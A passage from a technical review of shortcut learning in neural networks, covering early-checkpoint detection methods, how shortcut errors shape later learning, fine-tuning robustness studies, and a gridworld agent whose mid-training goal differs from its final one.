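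Their test on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad categories, is closer to what a developer would face, because nobody had named a shortcut in advance. They trained a network from random weights and inspected its clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, the insect class had split, with one cluster made up of insects on green leaves, and the network was misclassifying many frogs as insects. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced its answers showed that it still responded to the leaves at the end of training. After labelling the backgrounds by hand, the team found that the ordinary network correctly classified 80.8% of frogs in the minority group, compared with 96.0% of all test images. SPARE raised the frog figure to 92.3%. The early clusters therefore revealed a shortcut that lasted through training, though a person had to look at them and recognise the leaves.

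### Finding answers that settle in the first layers

A third method measures an image's *prediction depth*, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) recorded the activity that a sample of training images produced at every layer. For each image they wanted to measure, they found the sample images with the most similar activity at each layer and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this vote no longer changes. When the vote is nearly tied, as it often is early in training, the depth is undefined.

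A network needs few layers to detect easy features, so if it can already classify many images in its first layers on a task that experts find difficult, it may well be using a shortcut. One of the team's tests was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

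After one epoch, the network's answers for many images already settled at layer 4 or layer 40 of its 121 layers. These two groups stayed about the same size for the rest of training, while answers that were unsettled at first gradually came to settle at layer 88. Heat maps showed the early layers responding to chest drains and other irrelevant marks. Accuracy alone did not reveal this shortcut. The finished network ranked a patient with pneumothorax above a healthy one 94% of the time if the patient had a drain, but only 74% of the time if not. The pattern after one epoch was therefore a correct warning, though the network had evidently learned something besides the drain.

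A peak in the early layers shows that a feature is easy, but legitimate features can be easy too. Murali and colleagues treated the X-ray peaks as suspicious because they knew from outside the network that radiologists find the diagnosis hard. Their method also needs someone to look at the heat maps and decide whether the highlighted region should matter.

They also showed that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier than the core feature. They stacked two small pictures in each image, with the top one as a perfect shortcut and the bottom one as the core feature, then tested the trained networks with the top one blanked out. Accuracy stayed at 99% when the shortcut was a photograph of a plane or car and the core feature was an item of clothing. It fell to 51%, no better than guessing, when the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1, which networks identify in far fewer layers.

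### When the shortcut is nearly as hard as the core feature

Early detection had an advantage in most of these tests because the shortcut was much easier to learn than the core feature. For *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial data in which they could narrow this gap in difficulty. Each input is a string of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determines the core feature, which always matches the label. A separate set determines the shortcut, which matches the label with probability λ. The shortcut carries no information about the label at λ = 0.5 and predicts it perfectly at λ = 1.

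They used two kinds of feature. One was parity, the odd-or-even rule that Singh and colleagues analysed. Knowing all but one of the positions doesn't help a network predict the parity. The other, a *staircase* feature, depends on whether the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is negative. For the values +1, −1, −1, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the feature is +1. The first terms give partial information about the answer, and a network can learn the later ones step by step. Both kinds of feature are harder to learn when they involve more positions.

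In the main parity test, the shortcut had 4 positions, the core feature had 10, and λ was 0.9. A small two-layer network first learned the shortcut and followed it completely, and learned the core feature much later. In between, its errors corresponded closely to the minority group. In the staircase test, with 7 and 14 positions, the network learned the first steps of both features together, so at no point had it learned only the shortcut.

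Qiu and colleagues measured detection with the *Jaccard score*, which is the number of examples in both the flagged group and the true minority group, divided by the number in either. If the minority group has 50 examples and a method flags 80, including 40 of the 50, the score is 40/90, or 0.44. A perfect match would score 1. JTT and SPARE both identified the minority group well in the parity case. Neither method's score reached 0.5 at any epoch on a harder staircase task, with 10 positions against 14, or on images in which cats and dogs were the core feature and trucks and cars were the shortcut. Retraining on the best groups the methods found left worst-group accuracy at 42% on the staircase task and 53% on the images, about as good as guessing.

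A correction can still help when its Jaccard score is low. The published figures for JTT's list on Waterbirds imply that about 118 of its 257 images came from the two minority groups, which gives a score of about 0.31. Retraining on that list still raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. A low score matters more to someone trying to identify the shortcut, because more than half the images on that list were not exceptions to it.

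Qiu and colleagues also found that the network learned the two features with largely separate groups of neurons. Almost all the neurons that encoded the shortcut early in training continued to encode it, and the core feature emerged later in other neurons. Image networks showed a similar division. When the team retrained only the last layer of a Waterbirds network, once to identify the bird and once to identify the background, 135 neurons had substantial weight for the bird, 72 for the background, and only 6 for both. A network can therefore learn the core feature without unlearning the shortcut, which may remain in the finished network after the output has stopped following it.

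### How a shortcut's errors drive later learning

How often the shortcut is wrong mostly determines what happens after the network containing these neurons learns it. Qiu and colleagues worked this out for a network whose output is the sum of a shortcut part and a core part. This is a reasonable description of at least one real network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a Waterbirds network's scores for an image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background separately.

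Suppose the network has learned the shortcut as well as it can and has learned nothing yet of the core feature. The lowest loss it can reach comes from giving probability λ to whatever answer the shortcut indicates. Each example then pushes the weights in proportion to the network's remaining error, which is 1 minus the probability it gives the right answer. A share λ of the examples are majority examples, with an error of 1 − λ. The other 1 − λ are minority examples, with an error of λ. The core feature is right in both groups, so the two pushes towards it add up:

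λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

If the shortcut were unrelated to the label, the network would give every answer a probability of one half, and the total push would be 1/2. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a learned shortcut multiplies the core feature's gradient by

4λ(1 − λ).

The core feature at first develops at about 36% of its normal speed when λ = 0.9, 19% when λ = 0.95 (the correlation in Waterbirds), and 4% when λ = 0.99. When λ = 1, its initial speed is zero.

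The errors a proxy still makes drive later change in what the network learns. A perfect shortcut makes no errors, so once the network has learned it, nothing in the training data favours the core feature, and the shortcut is entrenched. A real network only approaches this point. Its confidence in the shortcut keeps growing without becoming total, so the core feature may still receive a little training. With an imperfect shortcut, the pressure to change lasts as long as the errors do. Given an unlimited supply of new examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at λ = 0.99.

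Real training sets are limited, and networks can also remove errors by memorising the exceptions. However small the minority group is, it supplies half of the push towards the core feature, so at λ = 0.99 half of the push comes from one example in a hundred. If the network memorises those examples, the push disappears and the shortcut stays. When Qiu and colleagues limited the data in the parity task, many runs ended with the core feature poorly learned. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same outcome in image classifiers, which often had perfect accuracy on minority groups in the training data but did poorly on new images from those groups.

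An engineer may get a better forecast than the early reliance score alone provides by tracking accuracy on minority examples from the training set and on new minority examples. If both are rising, the network is probably learning the core feature. If only training accuracy is rising, the network is probably memorising, and the shortcut is likely to last.

### Losing control of the output without disappearing

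The same model shows how a shortcut can lose control of the output and remain in the network. Let γ_c be the score that the core part adds in favour of the right answer, and let γ_s be the score that the shortcut part adds in favour of the answer the shortcut indicates. The total score for the right answer is γ_c + γ_s on a majority example and γ_c − γ_s on a minority example. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a score into a probability, the average loss is

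L = −λ log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − λ) log φ(γ_c − γ_s).

When γ_c is zero, the best value of γ_s is log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.20 at λ = 0.9. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls towards half that value, 1.10. Qiu and colleagues give this limit as zero, but minimising their loss gives half, which also fits their finding that strongly correlated shortcuts keep much of their weight. On minority examples, the core part determines the prediction once γ_c exceeds γ_s, even though the shortcut still contributes to the score and a probe could still decode it.

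| λ | Core feature's gradient, relative to no shortcut | Shortcut's score before the core feature is learned | Shortcut's score once the core feature is well learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | core feature not learned |

A conflict test on a checkpoint can miss this change while it is under way. At λ = 0.9, if the shortcut part keeps adjusting to its best value, the two scores become equal at about 1.42. The network gets every minority example wrong before that point and every one right after it. Accuracy alone would show complete reliance on the shortcut and then a sudden switch, even though the core part had been growing steadily. Recording the scores as well would show the network becoming less confident in its wrong answers before the switch. In real networks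 some examples would switch earlier than others, so the change would be less abrupt, but falling confidence on conflict examples should still be a useful early sign.

At λ near 0.6, the shortcut also became harder to decode from inside the parity network as the network learned the core feature, and the total weight on the shortcut's neurons fell. At λ = 0.9, the shortcut remained decodable even after long training, with or without a penalty on large weights. The table partly explains the difference, since a shortcut that is wrong 40% of the time never has more than a small score. Qiu and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a shortcut neuron gets no training on the core feature if its weight on each shortcut position exceeds its combined weight on the core positions. A weakly learned shortcut is less likely to meet that condition, which may leave its neurons free for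 other uses.

### Shortcuts that networks rely on completely

The strongest evidence for entrenchment comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A simple feature might need one straight cut, while a more complex one, in which the two classes alternate in five bands, might need four. In their main data sets, both kinds of feature could predict the label perfectly, so neither had an advantage in accuracy.

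To measure how much the networks relied on a feature, Shah and colleagues shuffled its values among the examples and left everything else unchanged. When they shuffled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. When they shuffled all the complex features, accuracy did not change. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature, which Shah and colleagues called extreme simplicity bias. They found the same with images that each joined a digit and a vehicle.

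This is what the formula predicts at λ = 1. Another of their results does not fit it as easily. They blurred the simple feature in 10% of the examples, so it could be at most 95% accurate, while the complex features could still be fully accurate. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, which made them less accurate on new data. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time should leave the core feature with about a fifth of its normal gradient, so there was some pressure to change. Memorising the exceptions may have been easier than learning the complex features. Remaining errors seem to be necessary for a network to abandon a shortcut, but they do not guarantee that it will.

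### What retraining the last layer shows

Shah and colleagues measured what the networks' output depended on, but not what else the networks had learned. To investigate this, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut did not predict the label. Vasudeva and colleagues later also retrained only the last layer.

Another experiment used stacked pictures like those described above, but the top picture was a digit that predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A retrained last layer could still identify the core feature with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but it did less well with cars and trucks. When the shortcut matched the label only 95% or 99% of the time, a retrained last layer did nearly as well in all three cases as a network trained without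 the shortcut.

They also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested the networks on the original images and on birds against plain grey.

| Share of training birds on the matching background | Worst group, original images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

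With the background removed, all three networks classified the birds about equally well. The shortcut had changed how much they relied on the bird but had hardly affected how well they could recognise it. Yang and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.4%, close to SPARE's result.

However, much of this ability may have come from pretraining on ImageNet. The networks had learned to distinguish many kinds of animal before they saw Waterbirds, and Qiu and colleagues report that a network starting from random weights fails to learn the birds at all. The results on the stacked pictures are better evidence that a network can encode a core feature while following a shortcut, because they don't depend on earlier training with other photographs.

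Qiu and colleagues traced the effect of retraining to the weights in the last layer. In the parity task, the average weight on core neurons was 1.6 times that on shortcut neurons before retraining. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, because the weight on the shortcut neurons dropped almost to zero. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data raised it only to 3.6.

A successful retraining shows that the core feature is decodable and that reliance on the shortcut could be corrected with little computation, but not that more training would have corrected it. Retraining also isn't guaranteed to remove the reliance completely. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the technique on medical images and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible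 to spurious correlations.

### Recent alternatives to an early checkpoint

Two studies from 2026 move away from ordinary early checkpoints. Fazla and Hashemi train a separate network and deliberately make it more biased. After each epoch, their method gives more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly those on which the shortcut works. It then freezes this network and trains a second one to learn what the first missed. Comparing the two networks lets them score the difficulty of an image's background separately from that of its bird. Training on the 10% of Waterbirds images selected with these scores gave a worst-group accuracy 11 points higher than ordinary training did. Because the first network is built to be biased, it shows what the shortcut is like more clearly than how far an ordinary run would rely on it.

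Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the exceptions after training has finished. By then the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so its errors no longer distinguish the groups. Kumar proposes that a network fits majority images with a shared rule but memorises minority images one by one, which makes its answers on them more fragile. The method blurs each training image and flags those whose classification changes. On Waterbirds it flagged about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Retraining with the inferred groups balanced raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

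The evidence comes from one data set and one seed, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. Preliminary experiments suggested that the signal was weaker at earlier checkpoints, as expected if it depends on memorisation. Of the 462 images the method flagged, 169 belonged to the minority groups, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.32, almost the same as the 0.31 for JTT's list. Waiting until the end of training therefore did not produce a more accurate list of exceptions, but it avoided having to choose a stopping epoch.

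## Coloured digits and textured photographs: shortcuts that arrive late

The backgrounds in Waterbirds and the chest drains in X-rays were easier to learn than the core feature, so networks learned them in the first epochs. A shortcut can also be harder to learn than the core feature, in which case an early checkpoint may rely on the core feature while the finished network relies on the shortcut. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) built an image task with both kinds of shortcut and proposed a formula for how much data a network needs before it switches from one feature to another.

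The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher, and the digit's shape is the core feature. Marty and colleagues also coloured the digits, using opposite rules in two groups of images, which they call environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. If one environment contains three-quarters of the images, a network that uses only colour can be right 75% of the time, but if the environments are the same size, colour alone is useless.

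The complex shortcut relies on a watermark, a column of 32 pixels along the right edge of the image. Each environment has its own set of watermark patterns. A pattern carries no information about the digit, but a network that has memorised which patterns belong to which environment can use them to identify the colour rule that applies, and the colour then always gives the label. The team could make this shortcut harder to learn by adding patterns. The shortcut fails in any new environment whose patterns were not in the training data.

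### One-off costs and costs per example

The formula comes from data compression. Suppose someone has to send the labels of N images to a colleague who already has the images. The sender can transmit a model that predicts the labels, followed by whatever corrections the model's errors require. A more elaborate model takes more bits to transmit but needs fewer corrections. Marty and colleagues propose that training on N examples leads to the model p with the lowest value of

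L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits each label costs because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The sender pays the description cost once and the other cost for every example, so simple models win on small data sets and accurate ones on large data sets. Elliott and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between regret and complexity in their gridworld agent.

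In this invented example, a colour model takes 200 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, a shape model takes 2,000 plus 0.1, and a watermark model takes 20,000 plus 0.02.

| Examples (N) | Colour | Shape | Watermark | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 2,100 | 20,020 | Colour |
| 4,500 | 2,450 | 2,450 | 20,090 | Colour and shape tie |
| 50,000 | 25,200 | 7,000 | 21,000 | Shape |
| 225,000 | 112,700 | 24,500 | 24,500 | Shape and watermark tie |
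| 1,000,000 | 500,200 | 102,000 | 40,000 | Watermark |

Each switching point is the difference in description length divided by the difference in loss per example. The switch from colour to shape comes at (2,000 − 200)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 4,500 examples, and the switch from shape to the watermark comes at (20,000 − 2,000)/(0.1 − 0.02) = 225,000.

Tests would correctly show that a network trained on 1,000 of these examples relies on colour, a shortcut that disappears with more data. A network trained on 50,000 would pass conflict tests for both colour and the watermark, but one trained on the full million would rely on the watermark. Early tests can therefore detect a shortcut that the final model won't use, or find none even though the final model will use one.

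Marty and colleagues call the range of dataset sizes in which a network relies on the core feature a robustness window, and this window can be empty. If the watermark model took only 2,100 bits to describe, it would overtake the colour model at about 3,960 examples, before the shape model gave the shortest total description, and no amount of data would produce a network that relied on shape.

To use the formula, the team had to measure the description cost of a neural network. They trained networks on larger and larger sets of examples and recorded how well each one predicted the next batch. The description cost is the total loss above the level at which the predictions stop improving. For instance, if the loss is 1 bit per example for the first 100 examples, 0.5 for the next 400 and 0.1 from then on, the cost is 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 250 bits. On this definition, a feature is simple if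 a network can learn it from few examples. Sparse parity should therefore have a high description cost, even though it can be described briefly.

### Predicted and observed switching points

Marty and colleagues tested the two switches in separate experiments. In the colour-to-shape experiment, colour was right 75% of the time, shape was always right, and there was no informative watermark. In the shape-to-watermark experiment, the environments were the same size, each had 50 patterns, and the team flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be at most 85% accurate. The watermark and colour together still gave the recorded label. Nobody has yet shown colour, shape and watermark taking over one after another in a single experiment, as they do in the table.

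In both experiments the team trained small networks from random weights on data sets of many sizes, until each network stopped improving. They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature among the test images, as Shah and colleagues had done. The observed switching point was the data set size at which shuffling the new feature began to hurt performance more than shuffling the old one.

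The networks switched in the predicted order. In the watermark experiment, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell as the networks learned the patterns. The team also varied the noise in each feature and the number of patterns. Making colour less reliable should lead to an earlier switch. In the invented example, raising colour's bits per example from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the switch from 4,500 examples to 3,000. More patterns should delay the switch to the watermark. Across all these variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where prediction and observation are equal, which rules out a large error by the same factor in every prediction. A high correlation alone would not.

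This is strong evidence for the trade-off in small networks on a simple task, but forecasting with this method takes a lot of computation. To estimate the cost of a feature, the team had to shuffle every other feature and then train new networks at many data set sizes. A designer would have to know all the candidate features beforehand, and the estimate would probably take more computation than training the network and testing it.

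Real networks also changed more gradually than the formula predicts. The formula gives an abrupt switch because it compares models that each use one feature, but a real network near the switching point used both at once. If reliance on an unwelcome feature is small but grows from one data set size to the next, a designer may therefore have some warning before the network relies mainly on that feature.

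Pretraining could move all the switching points, because a pretrained network already contains part of the description. Marty and colleagues suggest that this lets networks learn complex solutions from smaller data sets. If pretraining cut the description length of shape from 2,000 bits to 400 in the example, shape would overtake colour at 500 examples. But pretraining might also shorten the description of a complex shortcut, and so end the robustness window sooner.

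### Data set size and training time

The main limitation for anyone reading checkpoints is that N is the number of examples in the data set. Each point on Marty and colleagues' curves is a different network trained to the end on its own sample, not a checkpoint from a longer run. The results therefore apply most directly to pilot runs that save money by using less data. With the values in the table, a pilot on 50,000 examples would learn shape and a main run on a million would learn the watermark, even though both used the same kind of data and finished training.

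Applying the formula to a checkpoint means assuming that a network partway through a run resembles one that has finished training on fewer examples. This is most plausible when the network sees each example only once, because the number of examples it has seen then grows with every step. It is much less plausible when the network trains on the same images for many epochs, because N is then constant and the formula gives the same answer for every checkpoint.

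Qiu and colleagues did follow single runs on a steady supply of new examples, and their networks moved from the shortcut to the core feature much as the formula suggests. Unlike the formula's idealised learner, though, the networks did not always drop the shortcut completely. The time they took to learn the core feature hardly changed with the shortcut's reliability below a certain level, but rose steeply above it.

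A network can also learn a shortcut late in a single run on unchanged data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trained an 18-layer network from random weights on a version of Waterbirds in which the birds were 40% smaller. The network first called every bird a landbird, which was right for about 78% of the training images. It learned the background later, so the earliest checkpoints would have shown no reliance on it, but the network's final predictions on test images matched the background more closely than the bird.

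Lim and colleagues tested a measure of how easily a network can learn a given labelling of images. For each pair of images, they calculated how much a training step on one would change the network's output for the other. A labelling scores highly if images with the same label tend to push one another's outputs in the same direction. In their main experiments, with a pretrained network, the score was higher for the shortcut than for the true labels. In the run with smaller birds, it was consistently lower for the background than for the true labels. They attribute this to the true labels being closer to "always landbird", the rule the network learned first. The difference is small, since 77% of the birds in the standard training set are landbirds and 74% of the backgrounds are land.

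This is a single experiment, and "always landbird" is closer to a default answer than to a feature. A designer who looked at the answers would have seen that they were the same for every image and known to wait. The experiment still shows that a measure of which features are easy to learn can miss a shortcut when the model learns an even easier rule first.

### New data in the middle of a run

In all these cases, the later examples came from the same source as the earlier ones. If reliance changed, the cause was already in the training data, and a thorough enough study of the data and the checkpoints might have found it. But developers often change the data partway through, most commonly by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained network further on a new and usually smaller data set. A checkpoint from before the change cannot contain evidence of a regularity that exists only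 in the new data.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) made such a change deliberately in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph, using a different texture for each of the ten classes. Early in training, the texture matched the object with a probability they set. They then fine-tuned the networks on images in which the texture was highly predictive of the class.

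Their conflict images paired an object with the texture of another class. *Conflict accuracy* is the share of these images that the network classified by object, and *texture choice* is the share it classified by texture. The table gives averages over two kinds of network and three seeds.

| How often the texture matched the object early in training | Information the texture gave about the object | Before fine-tuning: conflict accuracy, texture choice | After one epoch of fine-tuning: conflict accuracy, texture choice |
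|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 30.5%, 6.8% | 4.7%, 82.7% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 24.3%, 29.0% | 1.7%, 94.1% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 15.4%, 55.8% | 0.6%, 98.1% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 8.8%, 74.7% | 0.2%, 99.4% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |

Before fine-tuning, the networks in the top row did not rely on the texture. They classified 30.5% of the conflict images correctly and chose the texture's class for 6.8%, slightly below the 7.7% expected if they ignored textures and spread their errors evenly over the other nine classes. After one epoch of fine-tuning, they chose the texture's class for 82.7%. After 48 epochs, the networks in every row chose the texture's class for all the conflict images and classified none correctly, so the early differences between rows had disappeared.

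The networks in the top row were also poor at recognising objects, since they got about 70% of the conflict images wrong. A stronger core feature might have lasted longer. In a similar experiment with textured handwritten digits, a small network whose textures had matched 25% of the time in early training still had a conflict accuracy of 63.3% after one epoch of fine-tuning, compared with 12.5% when they had matched 75% of the time. On this easier task, the effect of early training survived at least one epoch of misleading data.

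Park and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-10 test with seven fixed image representations, from raw pixels to the features of large pretrained networks, training only a final classifier. The classifiers chose the texture on 4.9% of conflict images when it had matched the label at the level of chance, and on 85.5% when it had always matched. Training the last layer on biased data created the kind of reliance that retraining it on balanced data can remove. Probing a checkpoint therefore cannot determine which feature the model will use after fine-tuning, because the same internal features can support either one.

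Accuracy on ordinary test images would not have revealed the difference either. For one pretrained network, a classifier was trained with textures that matched half the time, and another was trained on degraded images with perfectly matching textures. They scored 89.4% and 89.1% on ordinary test images, but 72.5% and 3.7% on conflict images.

Two quick checks could have revealed the coming rise in texture choice. One was to measure how well the texture predicted the class in the fine-tuning data, which requires no training but does require suspecting the texture. The other was to fine-tune briefly from the checkpoint and then run a conflict test. For the networks in the top row, the first epoch of fine-tuning produced about 81% of the eventual rise. Park and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep a shortcut unreliable throughout training, and that doing so early does not work as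 a "one-time inoculation". Their textures were artificial, so naturally occurring shortcuts may not produce the change at the same speed.

### Robustness that peaks during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not need a planted shortcut to change what a network can cope with. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested pretrained image networks after every epoch of fine-tuning, both on the usual test images and on new collections that differed from them. Networks with higher accuracy on the usual images generally have higher accuracy on the new ones too, so the team asked whether a network did better on the new images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They defined *effective robustness* as

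ρ = acc_new − β(acc_usual),

where β gives the accuracy on new images that is typical of fully trained networks with the same ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR-10 and a later test set called CIFAR-10.1, they fitted

logit β(x) = 0.8318 · logit(x) − 0.4736, with logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)).

The network in the next table is invented, but the typical accuracies come from this formula.

| | Usual test | New test | Typical for the new test | Effective robustness | New accuracy ÷ usual accuracy |
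|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through fine-tuning | 90% | 82% | 79.5% | 2.5 points | 0.911 |
| End of fine-tuning | 95% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 0 | 0.924 |

The network becomes more accurate on both tests and loses all its effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues observed this pattern in real networks. Effective robustness rose until the middle of fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy on both the usual and the new images kept rising. By the end, effective robustness had vanished on one new version of the ImageNet test, though some remained on two others. Networks trained from random weights showed no significant effective robustness at any stage.

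The midway networks differed in kind from ordinary ones. In one comparison, 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every network in a large reference collection, and a pretrained network at its peak classified 10% of those correctly. The team tried to preserve this advantage by mixing pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. The mixing kept one network's accuracy on the old task at 63%, compared with 39% without it, but did not raise effective robustness at the end of fine-tuning.

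The direction of the trend can depend on how robustness is defined. In the last column of the table, the ratio of new to usual accuracy rises while effective robustness falls to zero. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, found the same disagreement in fifteen real runs that trained networks to copy a pretrained network's attention patterns. The ratio rose with training length (correlation 0.978), but robustness measured against a fitted baseline fell. Ponnock also found that networks stopped early had looked less robust than fine-tuned ones partly because they were not fully trained. For two of three seeds, full training shrank the gap below the threshold set in advance.

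In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found that robustness to adversarial images and robustness to unfamiliar styles change differently during fine-tuning. They tracked 231 models, testing as often as every 50 steps early on. Adversarial images are ones an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. On a collection of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy on adversarial images climbed to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on pictures in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches, rose, levelled off and stayed close to ordinary accuracy, with a slight decline late on. Most of the apparent conflict with Andreassen and colleagues comes from the choice of measure, since accuracy on new images did not fall in their study either.

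In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and tested six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 30,000. Success on familiar tasks rose almost steadily, while success on altered versions of those tasks rose and then fell. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best score on familiar tasks would therefore have passed over one that did better on the altered versions.

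Xu and colleagues also measured how well the model's internal activity matched the meaning of the instruction at each checkpoint. Ranking the six checkpoints by this match gave nearly the same order as ranking them by success on the altered tasks. The rank correlation was 0.943, which for six checkpoints without ties means that one neighbouring pair changed places. The match is a promising warning sign, but the evidence comes from six points along one training trajectory. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model was learning shortcuts, because the ordinary test tasks were nearly identical to the training tasks, but they did not identify one. Andreassen and colleagues did not name a feature behind the loss of robustness either. A developer can tell from falling robustness that something has changed, but needs a conflict test to find out whether a proxy is responsible.

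The switch to the fine-tuning data triggered these declines, but the data stayed the same while they happened. Whether an early checkpoint could have been used to predict them therefore depends on whether it comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining has not been trained on the new data, while one from the first steps of fine-tuning has, but may have been saved when robustness was still rising or at its peak, so the model looks more robust than it will be at the end.

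## A gridworld agent that heads for the corner before it seeks the cheese

The fine-tuning studies measured a loss of robustness without identifying the feature behind it. In a small enough simulated world, researchers can check what an agent does in every possible situation and track its apparent goal across checkpoints. Elliott and colleagues did this with a simplified version of the mouse-and-cheese maze. In many of their training runs, the mouse at first drifted up and to the left, later headed for the top-left corner, and finally went straight to the cheese. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run shows a goal that the finished agent does not have.

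### The grid and the three policies

The grid measures 13 × 13 cells, with a border of walls around an open 11 × 11 interior. The mouse and the cheese start in different cells, which gives 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible starting arrangements. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A mouse that reaches the cheese on step T gets a reward of γ^(T−1), which shrinks with time because the *discount* γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.98, the reward is 0.83 on step 10 and 0.68 on step 20.

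Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network on gridworld levels. The cheese was in a random cell in a share α of the levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. Each training step used 9,600 episodes, and a run lasted 8,138 steps. Because the grid is so small, they could calculate each checkpoint's regret exactly instead of estimating it from a sample.

Three main policies appeared after the untrained network's random behaviour. The table gives average rewards for a mouse that follows each policy perfectly, calculated from the rules of the grid with γ = 0.98, and the regret when α = 0.6.

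| Policy | Reward, cheese in the corner | Reward, cheese in a random cell | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Take a shortest path to the corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0 |

Elliott and colleagues used these settings in the run they show in most detail. At step 2,000, about a quarter of the way through, the mouse was following the second policy. They point out that if training had stopped there, a designer who wanted a cheese-seeker would have had a misaligned agent. By the end of the run, the mouse was going straight to the cheese.

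A conflict test at step 2,000 would have exposed the corner-seeking, but a designer could misread the score. A mouse that only moves up and left still gets the cheese whenever the cheese lies above it, to its left, or both, which happens in 29% of random levels. Someone who expected a corner-seeker to score near zero might conclude that the mouse had begun to look for cheese. Sorting the results by the cheese's position would prevent this mistake, since the mouse would never succeed when the cheese was below it or to its right.

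A few runs passed through another policy between the second and the third. The mouse had learned to go down as well as up, depending on where the cheese was, but it still never moved right (or the mirror image of this). This policy found the cheese in 54% of random levels. In those runs the mouse stopped heading for the corner in two stages, and a checkpoint saved between them would have shown the change half finished.

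### Which runs visit the corner

The mouse goes through all three policies only when α is between 0 and 1. When α = 0, every training level has the cheese in the corner, and the mouse learns to go there even if the cheese is somewhere else. When α = 1, nothing in training favours the corner, so neither of the first two policies appears.

Elliott and colleagues tested all twelve combinations of α (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7) and γ (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99), training 14 or 15 seeds for each. At every setting, the mouse began drifting up and left very early. The next stage depended on both α and γ. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some seeds skipped the corner. The team chose the settings of the displayed run because they most often produced both switches, but even there 2 of 25 seeds failed to show all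 three policies.

The timing of the first switch, from drifting to seeking the corner, was much more regular. It came close to step

687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ) − 180.2,

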